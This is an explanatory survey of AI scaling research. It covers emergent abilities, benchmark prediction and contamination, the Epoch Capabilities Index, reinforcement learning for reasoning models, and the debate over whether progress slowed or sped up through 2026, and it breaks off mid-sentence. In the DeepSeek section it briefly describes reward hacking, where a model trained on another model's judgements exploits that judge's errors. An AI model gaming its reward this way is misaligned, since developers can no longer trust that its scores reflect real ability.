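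For the exam questions, the threshold remained when Du's team replaced right-or-wrong scoring with the probability the model gave to the correct option. Their other continuous measure, the Brier score, adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options, so lower is better. It improved before the threshold, but was still no better than the 0.75 a model would score by giving each of four options a probability of 25%. The models were becoming less confident in wrong answers without getting better at finding right ones. Schaeffer's team had used a smooth Brier curve as evidence against jumps in LaMDA, a Google model, but such a curve does not by itself rule out a jump.

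*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared addition models that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. Even on a continuous measure, the largest loss on any token of the answer, the models fell into separate groups, some with the skill and some without it. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, concludes that the choice of measure explains only some reported jumps, because researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous measures and inside networks during single training runs. This fits the theory of Michaud and colleagues that average loss can fall smoothly even when a model learns many skills separately.

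The dispute matters less for users than for forecasters. Someone who needs a correct sum gains little from a model that gets nine digits out of ten right, so a useful ability can arrive quickly even if the underlying improvement is gradual. A forecaster who tracks per-token accuracy might predict it. That would not help with the thresholds Du's team found, because the probability of the right answer also stayed flat in those cases. The team adds that larger scales are not guaranteed to bring new thresholds.

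Researchers also disagree about what kind of ability emerges. Lu and colleagues, quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), attribute the reported cases to a combination of learning from examples in the prompt, memory and knowledge of language. If they are right, scale improves a few general-purpose mechanisms rather than adding a separate ability for each task. That would still support the second premise, because a mechanism that can learn tasks from a prompt is useful for many tasks.

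### Why particular abilities are hard to predict

Multiple-choice tests show the problem because a model's score depends on the probabilities it gives to the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.4. If it gives each of the three others 0.2, it answers correctly. If it gives one of them 0.5 and the other two 0.05 each, it answers wrongly, even though the correct option still has a probability of 0.4.

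In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues measured how much predictability is lost when model probabilities are turned into multiple-choice scores, using five model families and twelve benchmarks. For each question, they calculated how closely the models' results followed training compute. For about 90% of questions in a school science set, the probability of the correct answer among all possible continuations had a correlation above 0.75 with compute. That share fell to about 40% when they compared the correct answer with the other options, and scoring answers as right or wrong lowered the correlations further. Larger models also tend to give more probability to plausible wrong options, by amounts that vary widely from question to question.

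Averaging over many tasks cancels some of this noise, which is why Gadre and colleagues could predict an average over 17 tasks but not the individual results. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined published data in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. They found that, after a suitable transformation of the scores, linear laws relating loss to task performance fitted well in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend.

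The link between loss and ability depends partly on the training data. Two models trained with equal compute on different text can do well at different things, as *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) notes. The link is much closer when the data stays the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that loss then corresponds to ability even when researchers change the model's size, its design or the way it splits text into tokens. A developer who keeps the same data can therefore learn a good deal from small runs, but an outsider learns much less by comparing the losses of two companies' models.

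Newer methods do better by dropping the assumption that every task follows the same kind of curve. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that predicts a model's later accuracy from its earlier accuracy and its losses on individual tokens. Over 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve, and it worked on model families it had not seen in training. This is accurate enough to help plan a training run, but the method needs earlier scores, so it would be of little use for predicting an ability that no model has yet begun to show.

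### Putting many tests on one scale

A single benchmark is a poor guide to general progress, partly because it no longer separates models well once they get nearly everything right. Developers then move to harder tests, so models from different years may have few tests in common. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one scale so that these models can still be compared. It uses a form of item response theory, which examiners developed to compare students who took different exams.

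The method gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability (C) equals a benchmark's difficulty (D) scores 50%, and the slope (α) determines how quickly scores rise around that point. A program looks for the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores at once. Models tested on both an old benchmark and a new one link the two, much as chess ratings can compare players who have never met but have opponents in common.

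Suppose two models have capabilities of 2 and 4, and all slopes are 1. On an easy benchmark with a difficulty of 0, they score 88% and 98%, so they look similar. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 4, they score 12% and 50%. The formula gives the same two-unit gap in capability from either pair of scores, which makes the index useful for tracking progress over several years.

Epoch AI sets the index's units by giving fixed scores to reference models, so a ten-point rise does not correspond to a known amount of work or fraction of human ability. Equal steps on the scale represent equal gains in ability only if the S-shaped formula is right, which matters when someone uses the index to argue that progress is speeding up. The index covers only abilities for which someone has written a test. It also reduces each model to one number, so a model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at following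 a long story may get the same score as one with the opposite profile.

Kearns's work suggests that a single common factor extracted from many benchmark results tends to stand in for model size, since larger models do better at almost everything. Such a factor predicts scores well but does not show which abilities produced them. Kearns proposes a statistical model in which size influences several distinct abilities, and these influence the scores. It also allows for measurement error, and it predicted results on benchmarks left out of the fit better than an earlier method that ignored such errors.

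### Test questions in the training data

Models train on text from the web, where many benchmarks and their answers are available. If a model has memorised some of the answers, its score overstates its ability. For example, a model that can solve 60% of new problems and has memorised the answers to a tenth of the test will score 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6, or 64%. If it has memorised half, it will score 80%. Larger models can memorise more, so scores can rise with scale without any improvement on new problems.

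Developers can search their training text for benchmark questions, as Brown and colleagues did for GPT-3, but a simple search misses reworded or translated questions. Most leading companies do not publish their training data, so outsiders usually have to look for indirect signs. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, for example, noticed that one of their five model families behaved slightly differently from the rest, and suspected that its training data contained benchmark questions.

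Another sign is a score that changes when only the wording of the questions changes. Kearns cites several studies, some from 2025, in which rephrasing a question or altering the names in an arithmetic problem shifted performance sharply. A model that understands a problem about buying apples should give the same answer whether the buyer is called Anna or Omar. These shifts do not prove memorisation, since a model might have a real but fragile method. In either case, the original score is a poor guide to how the model will do on new problems.

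Averaging over many benchmarks cancels errors that differ from test to test, such as wrongly marked answers. It does not remove the effect of contamination, which pushes every affected score in the same direction.

### Tests that do not measure what they name

Even when no questions have leaked, a test called "reasoning" may measure something else. Psychologists call this a problem of construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is supposed to. Selective reporting can make the problem worse. Kearns cites a 2025 study by Singh and colleagues, which found that companies had distorted Chatbot Arena, a well-known ranking of chatbots, by publishing results selectively.

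Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, tested another possible explanation for good scores, that the training text happens to use the same words as the test. They trained models from scratch on different collections of web text and compared how often each word occurred in the training text and in the benchmarks. For models of 3.4 billion parameters, this comparison alone correctly ranked three collections by the accuracy they produced on all eight benchmarks shown. The collections with the best reputation for quality did not always produce the best scores, and an older one, C4, did better on a test of everyday physical knowledge because its vocabulary matched the test more closely.

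These collections also differ in other ways, so Kim's team ran another test within a single collection. They selected the documents whose vocabulary best matched seven benchmarks and trained models of 1.3 billion parameters on equal amounts of text. The average score on those seven benchmarks rose as the match got closer, by about 14 percentage points for each one-bit improvement in their measure. Scores on four other benchmarks showed no such trend. Someone who saw only the first seven scores would have concluded that the models had become better at common sense and science in general.

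Some of that gain may be real knowledge, because documents that share a test's vocabulary often share its subject. The models were small, had no post-training, and chose from given answers instead of writing their own, so the effect may be weaker in a modern chatbot. But the experiment shows that scores can rise on seven tests at once without any broader improvement. Gains on tests the developers did not have in mind when choosing the data are much better evidence for the second premise.

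## What have reinforcement learning and longer reasoning added?

Since 2024, developers have made models much better at mathematics and programming by using reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own attempts at a task, and by letting the model write a long chain of reasoning before it answers. These gains did not come from a lower pretraining loss. The resulting models, called reasoning models, need extra compute in training and more inference compute, which is the compute used each time a model answers.

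### How developers train a reasoning model

OpenAI released the first prominent reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* reported that o1 ranked in the 89th percentile on competitive programming questions and among the top 500 American students on the AIME, a qualifying exam for the US Mathematical Olympiad. Accuracy kept rising with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent reasoning. OpenAI did not publish the training method.

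The Chinese company DeepSeek published its own method four months later. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe an experimental model called R1-Zero, which they trained without any human-written solutions. They started from a base model with 671 billion parameters and repeated these steps:

1. The model writes 16 different answers to each of 32 questions. A short template asks for the reasoning first and the answer after it.
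2. A program checks the answers. In mathematics it compares the final result with the known one, and in programming it runs the code on test cases. Correct answers earn a reward, as does following the template. Nothing checks the reasoning itself.
3. The program compares each answer's reward with those of the other answers to the same question. The answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation.
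4. The program adjusts the parameters to make the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more likely and those of the others less likely. It limits the size of each change to keep training stable.

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs questions that the model can already solve some of the time.

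R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 of these steps, or about 5.3 million answers. The model's answers also grew much longer, and it more often went back over its earlier reasoning or tried another approach, although no one had given it examples of this during reinforcement learning. It may have seen some in pretraining. Guo and colleagues note that the pretraining text contained a lot of mathematics and code, as well as web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models.

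R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the public model, R1, DeepSeek added fine-tuning on readable examples and a second round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpfulness.

### What more inference compute buys

A model can use more inference compute by writing a longer chain of reasoning. Ord (2025), in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, read the results for o1 off a chart that OpenAI had published. Accuracy on the AIME rose from about 20% to about 80% as inference compute grew a hundredfold, roughly in a straight line on a logarithmic scale. If the cheapest answer cost one cent, the curve would look like this:

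| Inference compute | Cost per answer | Accuracy | Cost of each extra percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.01 | 20% | |
| 10 | $0.10 | 50% | $0.003 |
| 100 | $1.00 | 80% | $0.03 |

Each tenfold increase adds the same 30 points, so each point costs ten times as much as before.

Another way to use inference compute is to generate many answers. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 independent attempts, because 1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63. The right answer then has to be found among the wrong ones. For code, tests can do this. For numerical answers, a program can take the most common result, which works if the model's mistakes differ from one another. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised R1-Zero's AIME score from 77.9% to 86.7%.

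OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3, showed how expensive the last gains on a benchmark can be. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples. Earlier models had taken four years to go from 0% to 5%, according to François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, which runs the test (quoted in Willison, 2024). According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), a preview of o3 scored 75.7% with 6 samples per puzzle, at a cost of $2,680 for 100 puzzles. With 1,024 samples and 172 times the compute, it scored 87.5%, which about halved the failures. ARC Prize first estimated the cost of the 1,024-sample setting at around $3,000 per puzzle and later at possibly $30,000, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated*.

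OpenAI had trained the preview on the test's public practice puzzles, and the version it later released scored much lower. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the released version scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at its medium setting.

Some systems have several agents reason in parallel, as in one mode of Meta's Muse Spark (The Next Web, 2026). This can shorten the wait for an answer, but the total compute still grows with the number of agents. Meta also penalised the model during training for reasoning too long, so that it would solve problems with fewer tokens. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, which covers a newer test, notes that a model's score typically levels off as its reasoning time increases.

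### Scaling laws for reinforcement learning

The pretraining laws do not cover reinforcement learning, where researchers usually measure the share of problems solved instead of the loss. That share cannot exceed 100%, so Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, C is the training compute, C_mid is the compute at which the score has risen halfway from R₀ to A, and B sets how steeply the score rises. If B is 1, the score has completed 91% of its rise at 10 times C_mid and 99% at 100 times C_mid, after which more training of the same kind adds very little.

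The curve that Khatri's team fitted to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run closely predicted the second half. The ceiling depended on the method. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Allowing longer answers slowed learning at first but raised the ceiling. A larger model beat a smaller one's best score using a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute.

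Later work shows that the results of reinforcement learning depend on pretraining. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on records of chess games and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Models with a lower pretraining loss did better after reinforcement learning, and those that had seen more pretraining data improved faster during it. A language model with 1 billion parameters showed the same pattern in mathematics. In chess, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% to 28% as the total compute budget grew over the range of their fitted law. The first premise of the argument from scaling therefore still matters for reasoning models, because a lower pretraining loss gives reinforcement learning a better starting point.

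*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) compared models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that larger ones learned more efficiently from reinforcement learning, but the gains shrank as model size increased. At equal compute, the 32-billion-parameter model was initially ahead of the 72-billion-parameter one because it could complete more training steps.

Predictions are also less reliable outside the subject a model is trained on. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted curves to the first 200 steps of training, then continued training to step 350. The curves predicted mathematics scores well but were less accurate for programming and planning. One run was still improving linearly with the logarithm of compute, while another had begun to level off, and the two were hard to tell apart from the early data.

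Reinforcement learning may not follow a general scaling law. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained game-playing agents that were not language models. They could predict an agent's rating against other agents at up to 100 times the compute, but not its average game score. In one game, the best model size did not grow steadily with compute. They argue against expecting scaling laws for every environment.

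### Is this kind of scaling too expensive?

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning yields little for its compute, and that the early gains took little compute only because developers started from almost nothing. On OpenAI's chart for o1, a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised the AIME score from about 33% to 66%. The score rose about twice as steeply with inference compute, so going from 20% to 80% would take 100 times as much inference compute but 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute. A later chart for o3 fits this estimate, showing a rise from 26% to 88% as reinforcement learning compute increased 10,000-fold.

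Ord compares this with pretraining, where each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more compute than the last. Earlier estimates suggest that matching one such step takes about 1,000 times more inference compute. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many powers of ten as inference, it would take about 1,000,000 times more compute to produce the same gain.

This hardly mattered while reinforcement learning used a tiny share of training compute. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used only 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining, according to Khatri and colleagues. But once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, increasing it tenfold multiplies total training compute by 5.5. Ord thought xAI's Grok 4 had reached that point by July 2025 and that other companies were close. He concluded that most further gains would have to come from longer reasoning, which users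 pay for with every answer.

The evidence for these exchange rates is limited. They come mainly from one exam and one company, and OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes of its o1 chart. They also apply only to a given model and method. The results of Khatri and Shen suggest that better methods and better base models make reinforcement learning more productive, so a developer need not get the whole gain by running the old method a million times longer.

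Ord also assumed that pretraining had stalled. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) cites OpenAI measurements showing that the loss of its base models is still falling. Models have since solved famous open problems in mathematics, but it is unclear from those proofs how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning.

On Ord's figures, ten times as much reinforcement learning improves a model about as much as three times as many reasoning tokens. Which is cheaper depends on how much a company spends on training and on running the model. If its reinforcement learning already costs as much as its pretraining, the extra reinforcement learning adds 4.5 times the current training bill, while the extra reasoning adds twice the current bill for running the model. More training is therefore cheaper if the company spends more than about 2.25 times as much on running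 the model as on training it. Ord's argument is a good reason to doubt that reinforcement learning alone can continue its early pace, but a weaker reason to expect overall progress to stop.

### How much improvement does the base model's loss miss?

*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, 2026) estimated how much models improve when their base models' loss stays the same. The study responded to an OpenAI proposal to slow AI development by limiting how well base models may predict text. Critics had objected that models would keep improving through post-training, the stages after pretraining.

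Ivanov took 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and measured the loss of each one's base model on text newer than any of the models' training data. He then fitted an equation that predicts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the scale that combines many benchmarks:

ECI = a + b × (loss of the base model) + c × (release date)

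The constant c, the yearly gain among models whose base models predict equally well, was 6.9 points. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so progress at fixed loss was 52% as fast (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Measuring the loss on code or on web text made little difference. If the result carried over to the leading companies, a limit on loss would at most halve the speed of progress.

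Ivanov doubts that the result for open-weight models can simply be applied to closed ones. Closed companies may do more post-training, or do it better, and a limit on loss would push them to put more effort into it. Open-weight models may also gain by learning from the outputs of closed ones, while the leading companies have no better models to learn from. The comparison rate is also different, since Epoch AI's trend for the best models of all kinds is 16.6 points a year, and a gain of 6.9 points would be only 42% of that. The equation also does not separate reinforcement learning from other changes since 2025, such as better fine-tuning data or longer answers.

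### New abilities or better use of old ones?

Since reinforcement learning rewards answers that the model already produces, it might only make existing abilities more reliable. Researchers test this by giving the base model many attempts at each problem. Pass@1 is the share of problems a model solves in one attempt, and Pass@1024 is the share it solves at least once in 1,024 attempts.

Suppose a base model solves one problem 50% of the time and another 1% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first 90% of the time and the second never. Its average success rate on a single attempt (Pass@1) has risen from 25.5% to 45%, but it can now solve only one of the two problems, however often it tries. This was the pattern Cheng and colleagues found most often, especially in mathematics, and they cite an earlier study by Yue and colleagues that also found it.

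The opposite also happens. On a planning task called BoxNet, training on mathematics raised one of Cheng's models from 3.8% to 9.9% on Pass@1 and from 34% to 51% on Pass@1024. The team also compared 16 answers to each of 240 questions before and after training. The trained model used fewer approaches per question, but 12.7% of its answers used an approach found in none of the base model's 16. On one programming problem, all the base model's answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's answers used a faster search.

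An approach that doesn't appear in 16 answers might still appear in 16,000. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that making rare approaches more common can increase Pass@1024, the chance that at least one of 1,024 attempts succeeds, without adding new approaches. For example, a model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts has about a 10% chance of solving it within 1,024. If training raises its success rate to 1%, that chance exceeds 99.9%. For a user, this is a new ability, even if the base model could in principle have produced the answer.

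In the chess experiments, Shen's team could see the probability the model assigned to every move. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly raised the probability of correct moves that the model already ranked highly. On hard ones, it sometimes brought a correct move with a probability below 5% into the model's top three, but it also reinforced wrong moves. The trained models still struggled with continuations of more than five moves. Reinforcement learning seems able to make very unlikely solutions usable, but how much it helps depends on what the base model can already produce.

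### Do the gains spread beyond mathematics and code?

DeepSeek's scores at successive stages of R1's training show some spread, mostly to other tasks with definite answers:

| Test | After first examples | After reinforcement learning on reasoning | After fine-tuning on 800,000 examples | After mixed reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 59.0% | 74.0% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
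| MMLU-Pro (exam questions in many subjects) | 74.1% | 83.8% | 83.1% | 84.0% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (open-ended requests) | 50.1% | 55.8% | 62.1% | 87.6% |
| ArenaHard (difficult user requests) | 77.0% | 73.2% | 75.6% | 92.3% |

Reinforcement learning on reasoning raised the exam scores by almost ten points but did little for performance on open-ended requests. That performance improved most in the last stage, which also rewarded answers that a separate model judged helpful. Part of that gain may be specific to the tests, because DeepSeek used ArenaHard's prompt format to build the judge's training data.

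How training on one subject affects performance on others also depends on the model. Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks their scores moved in opposite directions. Adding programming problems to Qwen's training improved its results on programming but not on every other task. Fine-tuning on worked solutions generally caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

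The main obstacle to reinforcement learning on tasks such as writing is the reward, because no simple program can check whether an essay is good. A model trained on another model's judgements may learn to exploit that model's errors, which researchers call reward hacking. DeepSeek found that longer training on such judgements could lead to reward hacking, so it used them in only the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps.

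## Has progress slowed down or sped up?

Benchmark scores began to rise faster in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. OpenAI's pretrained base models, however, became only slightly better at prediction between 2023 and 2025, then improved quickly in 2026. Researchers disagree about what caused the 2026 improvement, and especially about how much of it came from AI helping to build its successors.

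### The plateau of 2024 and 2025

In November 2024, several news organisations reported that larger pretraining runs were bringing disappointing gains. According to The Information, OpenAI's next big model, code-named Orion, improved less on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported similar trouble at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and had since left, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. In a talk the next month, he attributed this to limited data, since computing power keeps growing but there is only one internet to train on.

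Benchmark results from the preceding period gave these reports some support. GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, by o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI. The research firm SemiAnalysis attributes the quiet period mostly to OpenAI's decision to make GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o cheaper and faster than GPT-4 rather than smarter.

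OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It was the company's largest model at that time, but not a reasoning model. By OpenAI's own launch figures, it solved 36.7% of the AIME mathematics problems, up from 9.3% for its predecessor, GPT-4o. But o3-mini, a small and far cheaper reasoning model, solved 87.3%. Sceptics took GPT-4.5 as proof that scaling up pretraining no longer worked. Others thought that it still worked but that reinforcement learning had become a better way to spend money.

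If pretraining had reached a limit, GPT-4.5 should have predicted text barely better than GPT-4. Outsiders could not check this because OpenAI had stopped publishing its models' loss, which measures their error in predicting text.

### OpenAI's loss record

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the loss of 13 of the company's base models, going back to GPT-3.5. He wanted companies to use the measure as a basis for shared safety limits. OpenAI scored every model on the same collection of code from its own codebase, which it had kept out of the training data. Pachocki gives the loss in nats per token, under the name log-perplexity, and the table also converts it to perplexity:

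| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Equivalent probability for each correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| The model that began to produce major mathematical results | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | about 50% |

The last column shows the probability a model would have to give every correct token to get the loss in the second column. These losses are much lower than Chinchilla's, which are about 2, mainly because code is more predictable than ordinary prose, so the two sets of figures are not comparable.

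Most of the improvement in loss came at the start and end of the record. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. It began to fall again with GPT-5.3. In that sense, the reports of late 2024 were right about OpenAI, whose released base models had stopped getting much better at prediction.

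GPT-4.5 is the exception, and it is evidence against a hard limit. Its loss was about the same as that of GPT-5.5, a model from 2026. OpenAI had therefore already trained a model that predicted code clearly better than GPT-4 did before it went back to base models that predicted about as well as GPT-4. The larger run lowered the loss, consistent with the first premise of the argument from scaling, but it did not add enough ability to justify its cost when reinforcement learning was adding more at lower cost.

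A model can also improve substantially while its pretraining loss stays the same. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149 and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. At Epoch AI's trend rate of 16.6 ECI points a year, the 22-point gain equals about sixteen months of progress. According to Pachocki, reasoning before answering does not reduce a model's log-perplexity, so that measure does not capture this kind of gain.

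Raschka reads the record as confirmation that pretraining never plateaued and was just boring compared with reinforcement learning. That is fair for GPT-4.5 and for 2026, but less so for the years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Raschka also asks for the same chart with training compute instead of the date on the horizontal axis. The lack of compute data is the main gap in what OpenAI published, because a flat line is what a scaling law predicts if GPT-5.2's base model used little more compute than GPT-4's, but would mean the law failed if it used a hundred times more.

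### Why did loss fall faster in 2026?

Three researchers at METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, measured the change by fitting two connected straight lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out an unreleased internal model (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. Going from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the first rate and just under one year at the second. Other ways of drawing the lines give a speed-up of between four and ten times.

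The slow rate averages two quite different periods. Between early 2022 and February 2026, the first line falls by less than 0.09 in total. The drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone was 0.08, and those models were at most a year apart. That early pace was at least half the pace of 2026, so an explanation must partly address why progress stopped for so long.

One answer is that OpenAI's pretraining research got stuck and then produced its gains all at once. On the forum LessWrong, *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that this should be the default explanation until someone finds evidence against it. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as the product of two years of research. According to gw, it is also widely known that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining during those two years. In this explanation, once engineers fixed the problem,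 they could apply all the improvements found in the meantime and use computing power that had been growing while the runs stayed small. Five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2, enough time for one or two further large runs if each takes three or four months.

The full record fits this account reasonably well. Loss fell by about 0.05 a year on average between GPT-3.5 in 2022 and 2026, when log-perplexity reached 0.76. A long stall followed by a rapid catch-up could produce that average even if the underlying speed of research did not change. The account also implies that the rapid fall will end when OpenAI has used up the backlog, but nine months of data cannot show whether it will.

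If the compute exponent of −0.050 that Kaplan and colleagues found for web text in 2020 also held for OpenAI's code, reducing the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 through larger runs alone would take about 37 times as much compute, and more if the loss has a floor well above zero. Better training methods and data can replace some of that compute. Steady growth in compute under an unchanged scaling law would make the yearly fall smaller over time, not larger, so either OpenAI's runs grew unusually fast in 2026 or its methods improved.

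AI systems may have contributed to those methods, but Pachocki places the larger effect in the future. He wrote that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining, similar to the one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027. If AI had already been the main cause of the 2026 improvement, he would have had reason to say so.

Toby Ord, quoted by Mowshowitz, suspects that the change is also partly an artefact of measurement. One possible cause is the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. OpenAI switched tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published figures may not correct for this. Suppose a model's total loss on some code is 9,100 nats and the old tokenizer splits the code into 10,000 tokens, for a log-perplexity of 0.91. If a new tokenizer splits the same code into 9,500 longer tokens, an equally good model has a log-perplexity of 0.96. An increase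 of that size would hide about two years of progress at the slow rate. The switch could have made the plateau look flatter than it was, but it could not have produced the later fall unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

Another possible cause is the test set, which OpenAI acknowledges is small. However, every model had to predict the same text, which reduces the effect of random quirks in it. A change in training data is a more serious concern. If OpenAI put more code into its pretraining mix in 2026, its models would get better at predicting code even if they learned little else.

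Figures from a second company make it less likely that the faster fall in OpenAI's loss in 2026 was purely an artefact. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer and the leader of the 2020 study of scaling laws, published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply to Pachocki. METR reads his chart as showing that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though less clearly. The change is less clear partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was nearly flat. That earlier progress supports the view that the stall was specific to OpenAI rather than a limit of pretraining in general. The two companies used different test data, so their loss levels are not directly comparable.

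### Why do benchmarks show no matching break?

If lower loss gives models broader abilities, benchmark scores should rise faster when loss falls sharply. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) did begin to rise faster in 2024, but the loss of OpenAI's models was flat that year.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined that earlier break with four measures: the ECI; an index of mathematics tests; METR's time horizon (the length of task a model can complete); and WeirdML (a test of writing code for unusual machine-learning problems). A flexible curve will always fit past results better than a straight line, so Epoch AI judged eight kinds of curve by how well they predicted later results. It fitted each curve to the results up to a certain date, checked the curve's forecasts for the next six months, then added another result and repeated the process.

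On three of the four measures, the best forecasts came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. Scores jumped once when reasoning models arrived, then rose two to three times as fast. Several curves that keep getting steeper did almost as well, so the exact rate is uncertain. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no speed-up. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that companies have not targeted in reinforcement learning. But WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, a short baseline for detecting a change.

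The three measures that sped up mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer and reinforcement learning works best. Progress in subjects without such checks may have been slower. Epoch AI also notes that longer reasoning, more reinforcement learning and more inference compute arrived within a few months of one another, so their effects cannot be separated in the data.

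Neither the ECI nor the METR Capability Index showed a similar break in early 2026. On 5 December 2026, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR proposed a reason in a short research note, which Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarises. A model's score depends both on how well its base model predicts the next token and on how effectively it uses many tokens in a row to work through a problem. Both indices let models write as much as they like, so improvement in either ability can raise the score. OpenAI's models have relied on the two in different proportions over time.

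In a simple version of this idea, a company gains 16 index points a year. In 2025, all 16 come from better reasoning. In 2026, 8 come from reasoning and 8 from a better base model. The index rises in a straight line, although the loss is flat in 2025 and falls quickly in 2026.

Kaplan writes that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised the capability scores of Anthropic's models but left their loss almost unchanged, which fits the first half of this explanation. The second half is harder to confirm. It requires gains from reasoning to have slowed at about the time that gains from pretraining returned, and the authors offer it only as a hypothesis. One could test it by giving old and new models the same small token limit. If the explanation is right, scores under that limit should show a clearer break in 2026.

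Alternatively, the indices may be losing their ability to detect such changes. METR said in the title of its November 2026 capability update that the relevant abilities "are getting harder to measure". An index cannot show much improvement in models that already solve nearly all of its tasks. The lack of a break is therefore weak evidence that the fall in loss made no difference.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

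METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines whether AI was speeding up the company's research. METR staff worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026, where they held about fifteen interviews with employees and saw internal training data and benchmark scores for unreleased models. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but no other payment.

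Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the ECI, known as the AECI. How much faster it has risen since October 2025 depends on the analysis:

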